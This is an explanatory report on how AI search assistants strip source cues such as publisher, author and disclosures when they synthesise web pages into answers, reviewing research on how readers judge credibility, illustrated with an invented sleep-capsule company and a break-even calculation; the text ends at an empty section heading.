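# AI-written answers and the cues readers use to judge sources

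## How an AI answer is built from web pages and what happens to the source cues

For about two decades, looking something up online meant reading a list of links. A search engine ranked the pages, and the reader chose which to open based on signs such as the web address, the publisher's name, the author, the date and the general look of the site. These signs are source cues, meaning anything that shows where information comes from and that a reader can use to judge it.

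A growing share of searches now ends in a written answer. In this report, an assistant is an AI system that searches the web and writes an answer from what it finds. It merges material from several pages into one new text in its own words, a process called synthesis. ChatGPT and Claude work this way when they search, and Google does something similar with AI Overviews, the summaries it places above its list of results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's figure of more than two billion users. The original pages appear as citations, which are links in or beside the answer to pages offered as its sources. Some also get a source card, a small panel with the page's title, domain, icon and a snippet of its text.

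In LMU's *AI and search engines* (2025), an interview with Mario Haim, a communication scientist at LMU Munich, Haim says people learned to judge search results in a fraction of a second, mostly without noticing, by their position and by signs of reliability such as a Wikipedia link or a quality newspaper's address. "These signals are missing in AI summaries," he says, and every answer has the same font, style and smooth wording. The list of links also showed at a glance that several voices were speaking, whereas a summary leaves it unclear whose voices are in it. Haim expects people to start judging the provider, such as Google or OpenAI, instead of the source. He also sees a possible benefit for the many people who never got past the first link, because a summary that fairly combined several reliable sources could give them a wider view.

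Hannah Bailey, who studies digital persuasion at Carnegie Mellon University, focuses more on what replaces the missing cues. Bailey (2025) argues in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility* that readers take fluent writing as a sign of truth, and that an answer gains credibility simply by appearing inside a search engine, email program or document editor they already trust. A page of links was slower to use, but it pushed readers to open several sources and compare them. In this view, readers still have a credibility signal, but it now comes from the tool and gives them no information about the page. Haim and Bailey are both making arguments, based partly on earlier research into trust in automated systems, and neither has measured how many bad sources readers reject when using AI answers or pages of links.

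### From the question to the answer

Most assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first fetches documents and then a language model writes from them. *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order: a query goes to a retriever, the retrieved text and the question go into a prompt, the model writes an answer with citations, and an interface shows the result. Companies publish only some of the details, so this section combines their documentation with descriptions of research systems of the same type. Any one product may skip a step or do it differently.

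The assistant often starts by rewriting the question. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks about the latest drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look at the results, and then send narrower queries to other search providers. Google calls its version query fan-out. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, Google may run several searches at once, including "best herbicides for lawns". Someone who typed that query would expect shops among the results. The person who asked about weeds may not know that Google ran it, and does not see the ranked list of results.

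At retrieval, the source cues are still largely intact, but they are available to the software rather than the reader. Google says its AI features fetch pages using its ordinary search index and ranking systems. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, which developers can add to Claude, returns each page's address, title, content and date of last update. Search rank is less well preserved. Xu and colleagues sent 55,393 trending queries to Google over 40 days in spring 2026 and found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. They infer that Google selects these sources by a separate mechanism. Fan-out alone might produce much the same pattern, since a page can rank high for a rewritten query but not for the original. Either way, readers can't use search rank to judge those sites.

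The most source cues are lost when a web page is converted to plain text. This is the first step in the standard pipeline, according to *Tessera* (2026). *PIXELRAG* (2026) points out that the conversion discards the grouping of items on the page, the hierarchy of fonts and the emphasis, even when every word survives. *HtmlRAG* (2024) makes a related case for giving models the page's HTML code instead of plain text. These projects aim to improve answers and don't study the credibility of sources, but a reader who distrusts a site because it looks like a shop is relying on the same layout.

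Extraction software also removes many of the words on purpose, to isolate the main article. The tool that Xu and colleagues used to collect cited pages for their study strips out headers, footers and navigation menus, where a site usually puts its name, its "about us" link and its legal notices. *DRAGON* (2025), a project on generating data to improve retrieval systems, instructed a language model to clean web pages by removing advertisements, logos, footers, copyright notices and irrelevant metadata, among other things. This was data preparation, not a live assistant, so it doesn't show what ChatGPT or Google deletes, but it does show what engineers tend to regard as clutter. Removing it is reasonable for their purposes, because a footer seldom answers a user's question. Giving the model screenshots, as *PIXELRAG* does, would keep logos and adverts visible to it, though the model might not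 rate the page any lower because of them.

Next the system selects passages. In the method *Tessera* describes, it cuts the text into windows of fixed length, ranks them by how well they match the query, and passes only the top few to the model. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude writes and runs code that filters the results before they reach its context window, the text it can take in at one time. Both methods select for relevance. A sentence such as "we make this product" is rarely relevant to the question, so it tends to be left out, but the page's address and title can be kept with the passage as labels.

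The model then writes the answer in its own style, so a hospital leaflet and a sales pitch come out in the same register. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured part of this effect on 11,000 real search queries. When they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini access to web search, the share of tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell by 40%. In AI Overviews, the share was 60% lower than in GPT-4o-mini without search. Words of certainty declined less, so the ratio of certain to tentative language rose from 0.39 to 0.49. Answers written from web pages therefore sounded surer than answers written without them. However, the study compares answers only with other answers, and the Overviews come from a different model, so these numbers don't show that the assistants deleted caveats from the sources. When Venkit and colleagues watched 21 expert users work with Perplexity,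 Bing Copilot and YouChat, 16 objected to overconfident language, which one of them called the "God Voice".

Citations bring some of the source back. In Anthropic's tool each one carries the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. There is no field for the author, the funding or a disclosure, and the date that came with the search result is not among the citation's fields either. A link also says little about how much of the answer rests on the page behind it. Google's *AI features and your website*, an earlier edition of its guide for site owners, explains that the system identifies further supporting pages while it is generating the response, so some links may lead to pages that agree with the text without having been its starting point. Perplexity displayed five sources per answer in the sessions that Venkit and colleagues recorded, but cited only 2.6 of them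 on average. Huang and colleagues found that AI Overviews reflected the content of cited forums and social media about 22 percentage points less than that of the average page cited for the same query. A reader who sees a Reddit link and discounts the whole answer may be discounting the wrong thing. (Some citations are also plainly wrong, which is a separate fault.)

The last step is display, where readers must point or click to see most of the surviving cues. ChatGPT users on a desktop computer can point at a citation to preview it, click to open the page, or press a Sources button to see a list. Budaraju (2026), in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, announced similar changes at Google: links right beside the text they relate to, a preview on pointing that shows the site's name or the page's title, the names of creators and communities on links to discussions, and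 labels on publications the reader subscribes to. Google added the preview for desktop users, and phone users cannot hover over a link with a finger. Budaraju's reason for the preview is that people hesitate to click when they are not sure where a link leads. Although that concern is about clicks, it amounts to admitting that the bare link had told readers too little.

In the study by Venkit and colleagues, 12 of the 21 experts raised problems with citation formats. One, who had never used numbered references at work or in daily life, did not understand them. Experts who used Copilot's hover preview reported a better idea of where the information came from. Some links in AI Overviews carry a text fragment, an addition to the address that makes the browser scroll to the cited passage. This helps readers check a sentence, but it can also land them below the masthead and byline. Britain's competition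 authority now requires clearer attribution of content in Google's AI features, according to *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK* (Southern, 2026).

### An invented page about sleep

Drowsewell, a company invented here to illustrate these losses, sells herbal sleep capsules. Its website has an article called "How to fall asleep faster". The domain is the company's name, and its logo is at the top of the page. The byline is "The Drowsewell Team", and the date is March 2022. Halfway down, there is a shop button beside adverts for a three-month supply. In small type in the footer, the company discloses that it makes and sells the capsules. In an ordinary search, the page ranks ninth, below pages from two hospitals. The article says: "We gave our extract to 24 customers. People who took it fell asleep 17 minutes sooner."

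Now someone asks an assistant what helps people fall asleep. One of the rewritten queries is about herbal extracts, and the Drowsewell page ranks second for it. The extractor keeps the article and drops the rest of the page. The article happens to be split into windows between the two sentences, and only the one about 17 minutes scores well enough to reach the model. The answer reads, "Some herbal extracts can help people fall asleep about 17 minutes sooner," followed by a small link.

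| Source cue | After retrieval | After extraction | After selection | In the written sentence | On the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | present | kept as a label | kept as a label | gone | small link or hover |
| Logo | present | gone | gone | gone | icon on a source card, or click |
| Author | present | sometimes kept | gone | gone | click |
| Date | present | kept as a label | kept as a label | gone | click |
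| Shop button | present | gone | gone | gone | click |
| Adverts | present | gone | gone | gone | click |
| Disclosure | present | gone | gone | gone | click |
| Search rank | second, for a query the reader never typed | may be kept | may be kept | gone | gone, unless the page is also in a list below |

The pipeline therefore hides most of the cues but destroys few of them. One click brings back everything except the rank. The domain survives in a form that lets a careful reader try lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar page to find out from other sites who is behind it. But on the Drowsewell site, the reader saw the shop button together with the claim, without having to look for it. In the assistant's answer, the reader sees the claim first, detached from its seller, and has to become suspicious before any of the cues can help.

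Even in the example, the model could have avoided this. It had the domain as a label and could have written "the maker of one herbal capsule reports", or it could have left the claim out.

### Three claims and a break-even point

The worry that Haim and Bailey describe depends on three separate claims: that the cues are lost, that readers used them to reject bad sources, and that the assistant does not reject those sources itself. People often treat these as one claim, but the worry fails if any of the three is badly wrong. If readers never looked at the byline or the domain, hiding them does little harm. And if the assistant rejects the Drowsewell page before writing its answer, the reader doesn't need to see the shop button.

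The companies say that they filter sources. Google's guide says that its AI features rely on ranking systems that favour high-quality content and on other systems that block spam. Google promises an even higher bar for reliable sources on topics that affect health or money. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's ranking aims to find relevant and reliable information, and Anthropic lets developers block domains they distrust. These statements describe aims or options and include no success rates. Google and OpenAI also leave some of the checking to readers. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that the summaries "can and will make mistakes" and tells users to check important information in more than one place. OpenAI tells users to open the cited source and see whether it supports the answer.

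A little arithmetic shows how the claims fit together. Let s be the share of unreliable claims among those a reader meets in ordinary search results, and r the reader's chance of rejecting such a claim. Let s' and r' be the same two quantities for AI answers, where s' also includes any errors the assistant adds itself. The share of claims that are unreliable and get past the reader is then s(1 − r) in search and s'(1 − r') in AI answers. AI answers do more harm when

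s'(1 − r') > s(1 − r).

Suppose that readers reject 40% of unreliable claims in search results but only 10% in AI answers. These values are illustrative, not measured. Readers then believe equal numbers of unreliable claims from each source when s'/s = (1 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.1) = 2/3, so the assistant must cut unreliable claims by a third to break even. For example, if 15 of every 100 claims in search results are unreliable, a reader rejects 6 of them and believes 9. If the assistant lets through 10 in every 100, the reader rejects 1 and still believes 9.

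The result depends heavily on how well readers spotted unreliable claims in search. If they rejected only 5% of them in search and reject none in AI answers, the assistant needs to remove only 5%. If they rejected 80% in search and reject 10% in AI answers, it has to remove more than three quarters. The formula treats every false claim as equally harmful, assumes that people read the same number of claims either way, and leaves out true claims that a suspicious reader wrongly rejects.

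The four quantities are not independent. An assistant may be best at removing crude pages, such as those with flashing adverts and miracle cures, which readers were probably already rejecting. If it removed exactly the 6 claims in the example that the reader would have caught, s' would fall by 40%, but the reader would still believe the other 9. Readers benefit when the assistant removes claims they would otherwise have believed, and a low s' alone does not show whether that has happened.

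Surveys, reader experiments, click records, audits of assistants and trials of new designs each provide evidence about at least one of these four quantities.

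## Surveys and observation of how people judge online sources

For more than twenty years, researchers have asked people how they judge websites and watched them do it. Their findings bear on r, the reader's chance of rejecting an unreliable claim in ordinary search results. They have not produced a single value of r, which varies a great deal with the reader and the page. The research is more useful for finding out which cues people use to judge sources and whether those cues are reliable.

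### What people mention when they judge a website

*How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues, 2002), from Stanford University's Persuasive Technology Lab, was one of the largest early studies. It covered 100 live websites, ten in each of ten categories such as health, news, finance and shopping. The researchers recruited 2,684 people through charities, which received five dollars for each supporter who took part. Each participant visited two randomly chosen sites from one category, decided which was more credible, and could comment on each. Two coders sorted the 2,440 comments by the features they mentioned, and a third settled disagreements. A comment could count under more than one feature.

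The most common heading by far was "design look", which covered layout, fonts, images and colours. It came up in 46.1% of comments. One man from Virginia admitted that this was superficial, but said he first noticed that one site was a soothing green, like money, and the other a jarring purple.

| What the comment mentioned | Share of comments | Kind of cue |
|---|---|---|
| Design look | 46.1% | appearance |
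| Structure of the information | 28.5% | appearance |
| Focus of the information | 25.1% | content |
| Company's motive | 15.5% | who is behind it |
| Usefulness of the information | 14.8% | content |
| Accuracy of the information | 14.3% | content |
| Name recognition and reputation | 14.1% | who is behind it |
| Advertising | 13.8% | appearance |
| Bias | 11.6% | content |
| Tone of the writing | 9.0% | content |
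| Identity of the site's operator | 8.8% | who is behind it |
| How well the site works | 8.6% | experience of using it |
| Customer service | 6.4% | experience of using it |
| Past experience with the site | 4.6% | experience of using it |
| Clarity of the information | 3.7% | content |
| A test the user tried, such as a search | 3.6% | experience of using it |
| Readability | 3.6% | appearance |
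| Affiliations | 3.4% | who is behind it |

The grouping in the last column is not the researchers' own. People rarely mentioned some cues that consumer advocates care about. Sponsorship appeared in 2.3% of comments and privacy policies in fewer than 1%, and nobody mentioned whether a site corrected its mistakes.

People's comments varied with the kind of site. Bias came up in 30.2% of comments on news sites, and advertising in 21.3% of comments on health sites. On shopping sites, a quarter of comments mentioned the company's name or reputation. In a parallel study, 15 health and finance experts looked at the sites in their fields that the public had seen. The experts cared much less than the public about appearance and more about where the information came from.

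These are percentages of comments rather than of people, and comments record judgements imperfectly. Someone may mention a site's colours because they are easy to describe, and may trust CNN's site for its name without thinking to say so. The participants also had little at stake. Fogg and colleagues expected design to matter less, but still to matter, to someone looking up a treatment for a sick relative. "Design look" was probably also the broadest heading, and the coders had no heading for whether a page cited its sources or how recent it was. Some of the gap between appearance and everything else is therefore due to how the researchers counted.

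The study also did not test whether judging by appearance led people to the wrong answer. Many of the verdicts look sensible. When the study's scores are converted to percentages, the Mayo Clinic's site won about 77% of its pairings and the US National Institutes of Health about 72%, while a shopping site called ThymuSkin lost about 80%. People can give shallow reasons for a reasonable choice, especially if reputable organisations also tend to pay for good designers.

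### How a cue comes to matter

The result on privacy policies was puzzling, because in a telephone poll earlier that year people had said that such policies were vital. Fogg, in *Prominence-Interpretation Theory*, offers an explanation. A cue affects credibility only if the user notices it, which Fogg calls prominence, and then judges it to be good or bad, which is interpretation. Fogg writes the relationship as a product:

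prominence × interpretation = credibility impact.

Prominence is the likelihood that someone notices a cue, and interpretation is the value that person attaches to it. If either is zero, the cue has no effect. The telephone interviewers measured only interpretation, because their questions about privacy policies made everyone notice the policies, which almost nobody did on real websites.

Users notice and interpret one feature after another until they feel satisfied or run out of time. How much they notice depends on the topic, the task, their experience and their habits of mind, but Fogg suspects that motivation matters most. In an earlier experiment, spelling mistakes damaged a page's credibility more when readers had a greater need for the information. Fogg thinks this is because motivated readers spotted more of the mistakes. Interpretation also varies with the situation. Someone hurrying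 to book a flight at work is irritated by a pop-up advert that they might welcome while browsing for holidays at home.

The theory can be used to estimate how a cue's effect changes when an assistant moves it behind a click. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of every 100 visitors to the Drowsewell page notice the shop button, and that noticing it lowers their trust by 4 points on a 10-point scale. Averaged over all visitors, the button lowers trust by 2 points. If 100 people instead read the claim in an AI answer, 6 of them open the citation, and 3 of those notice the button, the average drop is 0.12 points. Readers who notice the button interpret it as before, but its prominence has shrunk in proportion to the share of readers who click.

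The real loss could be larger or smaller, because people who open a citation are not a random sample of readers. Some click because they already doubt the claim, so they would have least needed a cue like the shop button. Others click because the question matters to them, which is when a mistake would do the most harm. The features that remain on the screen, such as the fluent wording and the assistant's brand, make up more of what readers notice. That fits Bailey's argument that readers now judge credibility by the tool.

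Fogg calls the theory preliminary and accepts that it may look like organised common sense. The theory also doesn't address whether the user interprets a cue correctly. Whether readers lose anything when an AI assistant hides a cue depends on how reliable the cue was. Hiding a misleading seal of approval, for example, helps readers because a seal they don't see can't influence them.

### Trust in search rank

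Some readers decide to trust a page before they open it. For *In Google we trust*, Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues tracked the eye movements of college students using Google results, some of which the researchers had reordered. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when those links' snippets were less relevant to the task. When the order was bad, they examined the results more closely but still did worse on the task.

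Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment with 25 German students in 2016 and got a more encouraging result. With Google's own order, about 80% of first clicks went to the top link. When the researchers reversed the list, the same link, now in tenth place, still got about half of the first clicks. A link's position influenced where the students looked more than its relevance did, but relevance mattered more for what they clicked. Most of the students were studying library science or related subjects, so they may have been unusually good at searching.

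Relevance is also different from reliability. The Drowsewell article is highly relevant to someone who can't sleep. Neither experiment tested whether students would skip a relevant link because they distrusted the publisher.

In *Trust Online*, Hargittai, Fullerton and colleagues (2010) watched 102 first-year students at a public university in Chicago work through about a dozen everyday tasks on the open web, such as finding a map of Darwin's voyage or emergency contraception for a friend. More than a quarter said they had chosen a site because it was the first result. When a researcher asked one student what site she was on, she said she didn't know and that it was the first thing that came up. Another pointed to the paid links at the top of the page and said they were the most relevant.

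Only 10% of the students said anything about a page's author or the author's credentials. None of them checked, even when they said aloud that they should. But 48% of the students checked one site against another at least once. An earlier study of health searches by Eysenbach and Köhler had similar results. According to the literature review in *Health Information Literacy and Competencies of Information Age Students*, many participants in that study did not read "about us" pages or find out who owned the sites they used.

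The Chicago students had also filled in a questionnaire about how they check sources. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often"), they averaged 3.3 for checking who the author is and 3.5 for seeking out other sources to confirm information. Hargittai and colleagues found no relationship between students' answers about confirming information and how they behaved in the session. This comparison may exaggerate the problem, because the questionnaire asked about schoolwork and most of the tasks were ordinary errands. Even so, people's survey answers are weak evidence that they check their sources, since the answers may mostly reflect what people think they ought to do.

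Students who accepted the first result were relying on Google to judge sources for them. Haim expects people who read AI answers to judge the provider instead of the source, but some of these students were already doing that in 2007. For them r was already low, and an AI answer removes few cues that they were using.

The same students did pay attention to familiar names, however. They trusted WebMD and Planned Parenthood on health, and many went straight to SparkNotes, a study-guide site, for *Romeo and Juliet*. That habit works only when readers can see who published the text. Some students also trusted addresses ending in .org, which anyone can register.

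### Fact checkers, historians and students

*Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) gives the fullest account of skilled and unskilled checking. The researchers gave the same tasks to 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 first-year students at Stanford. They included historians because historians judge sources for a living, although mostly on paper. Participants used live websites on a laptop and said what they were thinking while the researchers recorded the screen. Before each task, the researchers reminded them that they could leave the page and search for anything.

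In the first task, participants had up to ten minutes to evaluate two articles about bullying. One was on the website of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The other was from the American College of Pediatricians, a group with an estimated 200 to 500 members that broke away from the Academy in 2002 because it opposed adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article advised schools not to design anti-bullying programmes around any particular group of pupils. Several studies have found that gay pupils are more likely to be bullied, but the article did not mention this.

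The researchers gave each participant's conclusion about each site 2 points if it was specific, correct and well-founded, 1 if it was vague or undecided, and 0 if it was wrong, for example if the participant treated the two organisations as equally trustworthy.

| Task and measure | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| College site, mean score out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Academy site, mean score out of 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
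| Minimum-wage site, mean score out of 4 before any hint | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Found the firm behind the minimum-wage site | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Lawsuit funding, mean score out of 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Lawsuit funding, mean time to find the backer | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

The historians were more divided than their average score suggests. Only one set of scores fits the mean and standard deviation for the College site: three historians scored 2 points, one scored 1 and six scored 0. Among the students, four must have scored 1 and the other 21 scored 0. When asked which site was more reliable, every fact checker chose the Academy, while 60% of the students chose the College. Because they checked poorly, many students trusted the splinter group and undervalued the largest professional body in the field.

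The fact checkers did well because they hardly read the article at first. Checker C spent eight seconds on the College's page before typing the organisation's name into Google. He learned from Wikipedia why the group had been founded, saw links to critical reports, and went back to the article after a minute and twenty seconds. He could then interpret its advice that "no group should be singled out", which he said was often code for pupils who were gay or not white. He added that he would never have known this from the article alone.

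Wineburg and McGrew call this first step taking bearings, after a hiker checking a compass before entering an unfamiliar forest. On the web it is usually done through lateral reading, which the fact checkers did by opening new browser tabs. Most of the historians and students read vertically instead, staying on the site, moving up and down the page and judging it by what they found there. Fact checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average. Nine of the 25 students never left it, and the 16 who did took an average of 100 seconds.

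Vertical readers looked for the signs of a respectable medical site, and the College's site had them all: an official-looking logo, a .org address, an abstract and a doctor's name on the article. One student said that even the font and the logo made her trust it. Another thought that .org might mean government funding, and a third was pleased to find no banner adverts. Seven of the ten historians commented on the list of references, which included respected journals but also two Yahoo News blogs and the Free Dictionary. Their training probably worked against them here, because a list of references in a scholarly article is usually a sign of reliability.

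The second task used an article on minimumwage.com, which argued that raising US wages to Danish levels would increase food prices and reduce the number of jobs. The site describes itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, supposedly a nonpartisan research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both, but neither website discloses this. Participants scored 0 if they judged the site by its surface features and 4 if they discovered the firm's involvement.

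Checker A looked at the article for six seconds, then opened the "About" page and found the institute's name. She read the institute's description of itself, called it "profoundly not helpful" and searched for the name elsewhere. SourceWatch, a site that tracks front groups, described the institute as the product of a PR firm. She then found a radio story in which a *New York Times* reporter described visiting the institute's address and seeing no sign of it. This took a little over two minutes. Before the researchers gave a hint, 80% of the students had spent no time finding out who ran the site. One of them spent longer on an interactive map of state wage rates than on the article.

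Readers who left a page to investigate it also needed some skill at searching. One historian opened a new tab, but she typed the site's name as separate words and got results from the organisation she was investigating. Adding "conservative?" to the search did not improve the results. She gave up and went back to assessing the site's research, a more familiar task.

For the third task, participants read a short news story about nine school pupils who had sued California over job protection for teachers. They then had five minutes to find out who had paid the legal bill of more than $1 million. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur. Students were the quickest to find his name, but often took it from partisan websites without checking it. One found it in 34 seconds on a site run by a teachers' union, which opposed the lawsuit. Checker D took 50 seconds. She spent nearly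 20 of them reading the addresses and snippets on the results page, then skipped several links from groups with a stake in the case and opened Wikipedia and three news reports. Wineburg and McGrew call this pause before clicking "click restraint".

The College task allows a rough calculation of r. If a score of 0 counts as failing to reject the page, r was 1 for fact checkers, 0.4 for historians and 0.16 for students. If these people would reject nothing in an AI answer, an assistant would have to remove 16% of deceptive claims to leave the students no worse off, 40% for the historians and all of them for the fact checkers. These figures come from a single deceptive page and a small sample, so they are not estimates for the web as a whole. They do illustrate how the same change could leave a skilled reader much worse off and most readers only slightly worse off.

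The tasks also favoured lateral reading. Participants had to leave the minimum-wage site to earn full marks, because it did not name the firm behind it. That is a fair test of spotting front groups, but vertical reading would probably do better against crude scams. Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that working while a researcher watches is odd, and that different sites or a larger sample might have changed the results.

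Thinking aloud also has limits. It captures only what people put into words, so it misses much of the process if Haim is right that readers judge a search result in a fraction of a second without noticing. People may also be wrong about their own reasons. A student who says she trusts a page because of its logo might have trusted it without one, and finding out would take an experiment that shows the page with and without the logo. The fact checkers differed from the students in age and job, and knew far more about news outlets, so the study cannot show how much of their success came from lateral reading. Trials that teach lateral reading to other people are a better test of its effect.

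### A pilot study with ChatGPT

The Digital Inquiry Group, which grew out of Wineburg's research group at Stanford, has begun to study how students judge AI answers. *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* (Wineburg and Ziv, 2025) describes a pilot study in which students used AI to search the internet. The researchers asked them to evaluate a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. One student praised it for covering everything you could think of to ask, and another wrote, "It gave a detailed response." Wineburg and Ziv suspect that the confident tone of chatbots has the same effect as a professional-looking website.

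The pilot is very thin evidence. It takes up one paragraph in an opinion article, with two short quotations and no sample size, method or percentages. Readers can't tell whether the two quoted students were typical, or how many others complained about the missing sources. The pilot also included no comparison with an answer that had citations. Wineburg and Ziv say only that a pattern "may be emerging".

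This does agree with what students had said about websites. In the bullying task, one student preferred the College's article because it gave her more information. *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?* (Wineburg and Ziv, 2024) reports that the 3,446 high school students in the group's 2021 national study placed extraordinary trust in superficial features of websites. The amount of detail that impresses people on a web page can also impress them in an AI answer, because synthesis preserves detail much better than it preserves a logo or an author's name. Readers who have always judged sources by thoroughness can keep doing so with AI answers, which give them even fewer signs that thoroughness is a poor guide.

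### Which lost cues matter

Many of the cues an assistant removes were never good evidence of reliability. A publisher controls its own layout, logo, "About" page and list of references, and can make all of them look respectable. The College did this well enough to fool most of the historians. Wineburg and McGrew describe the ending of a web address as a weak rule of thumb and lateral reading as a strong one. When a site is polished but unreliable, readers may lose little by not seeing the polish, and some may become less trusting.

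A sloppy page is some evidence of a careless publisher, though a neat page is only slight evidence of a careful one. One participant in the study by Fogg and colleagues thought a site looked childish and thrown together in five minutes. Features that a publisher has no reason to fake are also informative. Drowsewell gains no credibility from its shop button or from the small print that says it makes the capsules, so readers can learn something from both. On the College's own website, one historian followed a link to Focus on the Family, an evangelical organisation, and correctly guessed the group's agenda. Appearance is therefore too broad a category, since cues that count against a site deserve more attention than flattering ones, which are easy to fake.

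The publisher's name is the most important cue to keep, although it can mislead. "American College of Pediatricians" sounded authoritative to the students, and some of them checked no further. Checker C searched for the name and within seconds found an account of the group written by someone else. A reader who has only the claim about bullying, without the name, could still check the claim but would not learn that the group behind it had a record of opposing gay rights.

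Citations in AI answers usually let readers find the source's name, but they leave less room for click restraint. Checker D decided for herself which sources were worth reading, whereas an assistant has already made that choice by the time the reader sees its links. A web address also may not show who is behind a site. Checker A learned that the Employment Policies Institute was involved in minimumwage.com from the site's "About" page, not its address, and the institute's name led her to the PR firm.

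## Experiments that show, hide or replace the source

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested source cues in *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News* by showing some people news articles with their source and others the same text without it. The articles were less than two days old.

### News articles with and without their source

Each day of the study, the researchers took the most popular new article from each of five groups of American news sites. Two groups were mainstream, one liberal and one conservative, and the other three were low-quality. Each respondent judged whether three of the articles were true. Six professional fact checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the right answer.

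The first experiment ran on ten days in early 2020 with 7,274 respondents, according to an earlier draft by Aslett, Godel and colleagues (2021), *Testing The Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*. Respondents saw either the headline and opening lines or the full text, with or without the source. Those given the full text with its source read it on the publisher's own site, while those given it without the source read the same words in a standard plain format. That format resembles the text an assistant's software extracts from a page, so the comparison gives a rough measure of what readers lose when a page becomes plain text.

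In a second experiment, 3,006 respondents read full articles on the publishers' sites, and the researchers encouraged about half of them to search online for evidence.

| What the researchers added | Kind of article | Change in the share of people who rated it true |
|---|---|---|
| Source, to the full text | from low-quality sites | −7 points |
| Source, to the full text | from mainstream sites | +4.3 points |
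| Source, to the headline and opening | from low-quality sites | −6 points |
| Source, to the headline and opening | from mainstream sites | no significant change |
| Encouragement to search online | true | +7.1 points |
| Encouragement to search online | false or misleading | +5.9 points |

Seeing the source therefore made people modestly more sceptical of poor sites. Suppose readers reject 40% of unreliable claims when they can see the whole page and 33% when they see only the text. The break-even formula implies that an assistant would have to remove about a tenth of the unreliable claims to make up for the lost scepticism.

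An AI answer also drops most of the article's wording, and that wording helped respondents reach correct verdicts. Reading the full text instead of the headline and opening raised the share of correct verdicts by 8.9 percentage points when the source was hidden and by 5.9 points when it was visible. However, these respondents knew they were judging whether the article was true, so they probably paid more attention to the source than ordinary news readers do.

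The result for online searching seems to contradict the advice to read laterally. Encouraging people to search raised belief in false articles but had no significant effect on how many people correctly called them false, so the extra believers were probably people who would otherwise have been undecided. Partisanship did not explain the increase. Belief rose by 9 points among people whose politics matched the article and by 12 among people whose politics did not, and the difference was not significant.

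However, the professional fact checkers whom Wineburg and McGrew watched had searched for the organisation behind a page, while these respondents were looking for evidence about the story. Aslett and colleagues suggest one possible cause is "data voids", topics on which a search returns only unreliable pages. Few reputable outlets may have covered a false story in its first two days. If so, an assistant searching for the story would find the same poor pages and would help little as a filter.

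### When naming the publisher changes nothing

Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, got a different result. They showed 562 Americans 24 headlines in the format of a Facebook post, half true and half false. One group saw no source, another saw the publisher's domain in small grey text, and a third also saw a banner with the publisher's logo. The groups did not differ significantly in discernment, the gap between how accurate people thought the true headlines were and how accurate they thought the false ones were. The researchers then compared the grey text and the banner again with 1,845 people, and the banner still made no difference.

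Their explanation is that readers can usually infer from a headline what they would have learned from the publisher's name. Other participants' trust in each publisher correlated strongly (r = 0.73) with how accurate its headlines had seemed without a source. In a larger set of 600 headlines from 60 publishers, the correlation was 0.53 in one sample and 0.43 in another. If this explanation is right, the name should matter only when trust in the publisher doesn't match the headline's plausibility, as when a distrusted site publishes something plausible. A sixth study, with 2,007 people, confirmed this. Naming a distrusted publisher lowered belief in its plausible headlines but hardly affected belief in its implausible ones. Naming a mainstream publisher raised belief in its implausible headlines.

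Aslett and colleagues suggest that the two sets of results differ because visiting a website gives a much stronger cue than seeing a logo. That can explain only part of the difference, since in their own study showing the source lowered belief in articles from low-quality sites by 6 points even when people saw just the headline and opening. The choice of material may also have mattered. Popular new stories from poor sites may have been more plausible than the false headlines that Dias and colleagues used, which would leave more room for the source to lower belief, but neither team compared the two sets of material.

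Dias and colleagues compared true headlines with false ones, while the source effects in Aslett and colleagues' study compare good publishers with bad ones. Bad publishers also print many true stories. Dias and colleagues checked 120 headlines from distrusted sites that participants had found plausible. Of these, 65 were entirely true, 34 contained some falsehood, and 21 could not be verified either way. A reader who rejected them all because of the publisher's name would have rejected almost two true headlines for each false one. Some of the 7-point drop in Aslett and colleagues' study may have come from readers wrongly rejecting true stories, which the break-even formula leaves out.

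That is a reason not to judge single headlines by their publisher. It applies less well to a claim like Drowsewell's that people who took its extract fell asleep 17 minutes sooner, because readers can't independently check the number and the company profits from it.

Publishers' names may also be more useful in AI answers than they were on Facebook. Readers could often reject a bad headline for its wording, but an assistant rewrites claims from good and bad pages in the same sober style. More claims from distrusted sites should therefore look plausible, and in the headline studies, the publisher's name changed people's minds when a distrusted site made a plausible claim. This prediction extends findings on headlines to AI answers, and no one has yet tested it.

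### Summaries in place of pages

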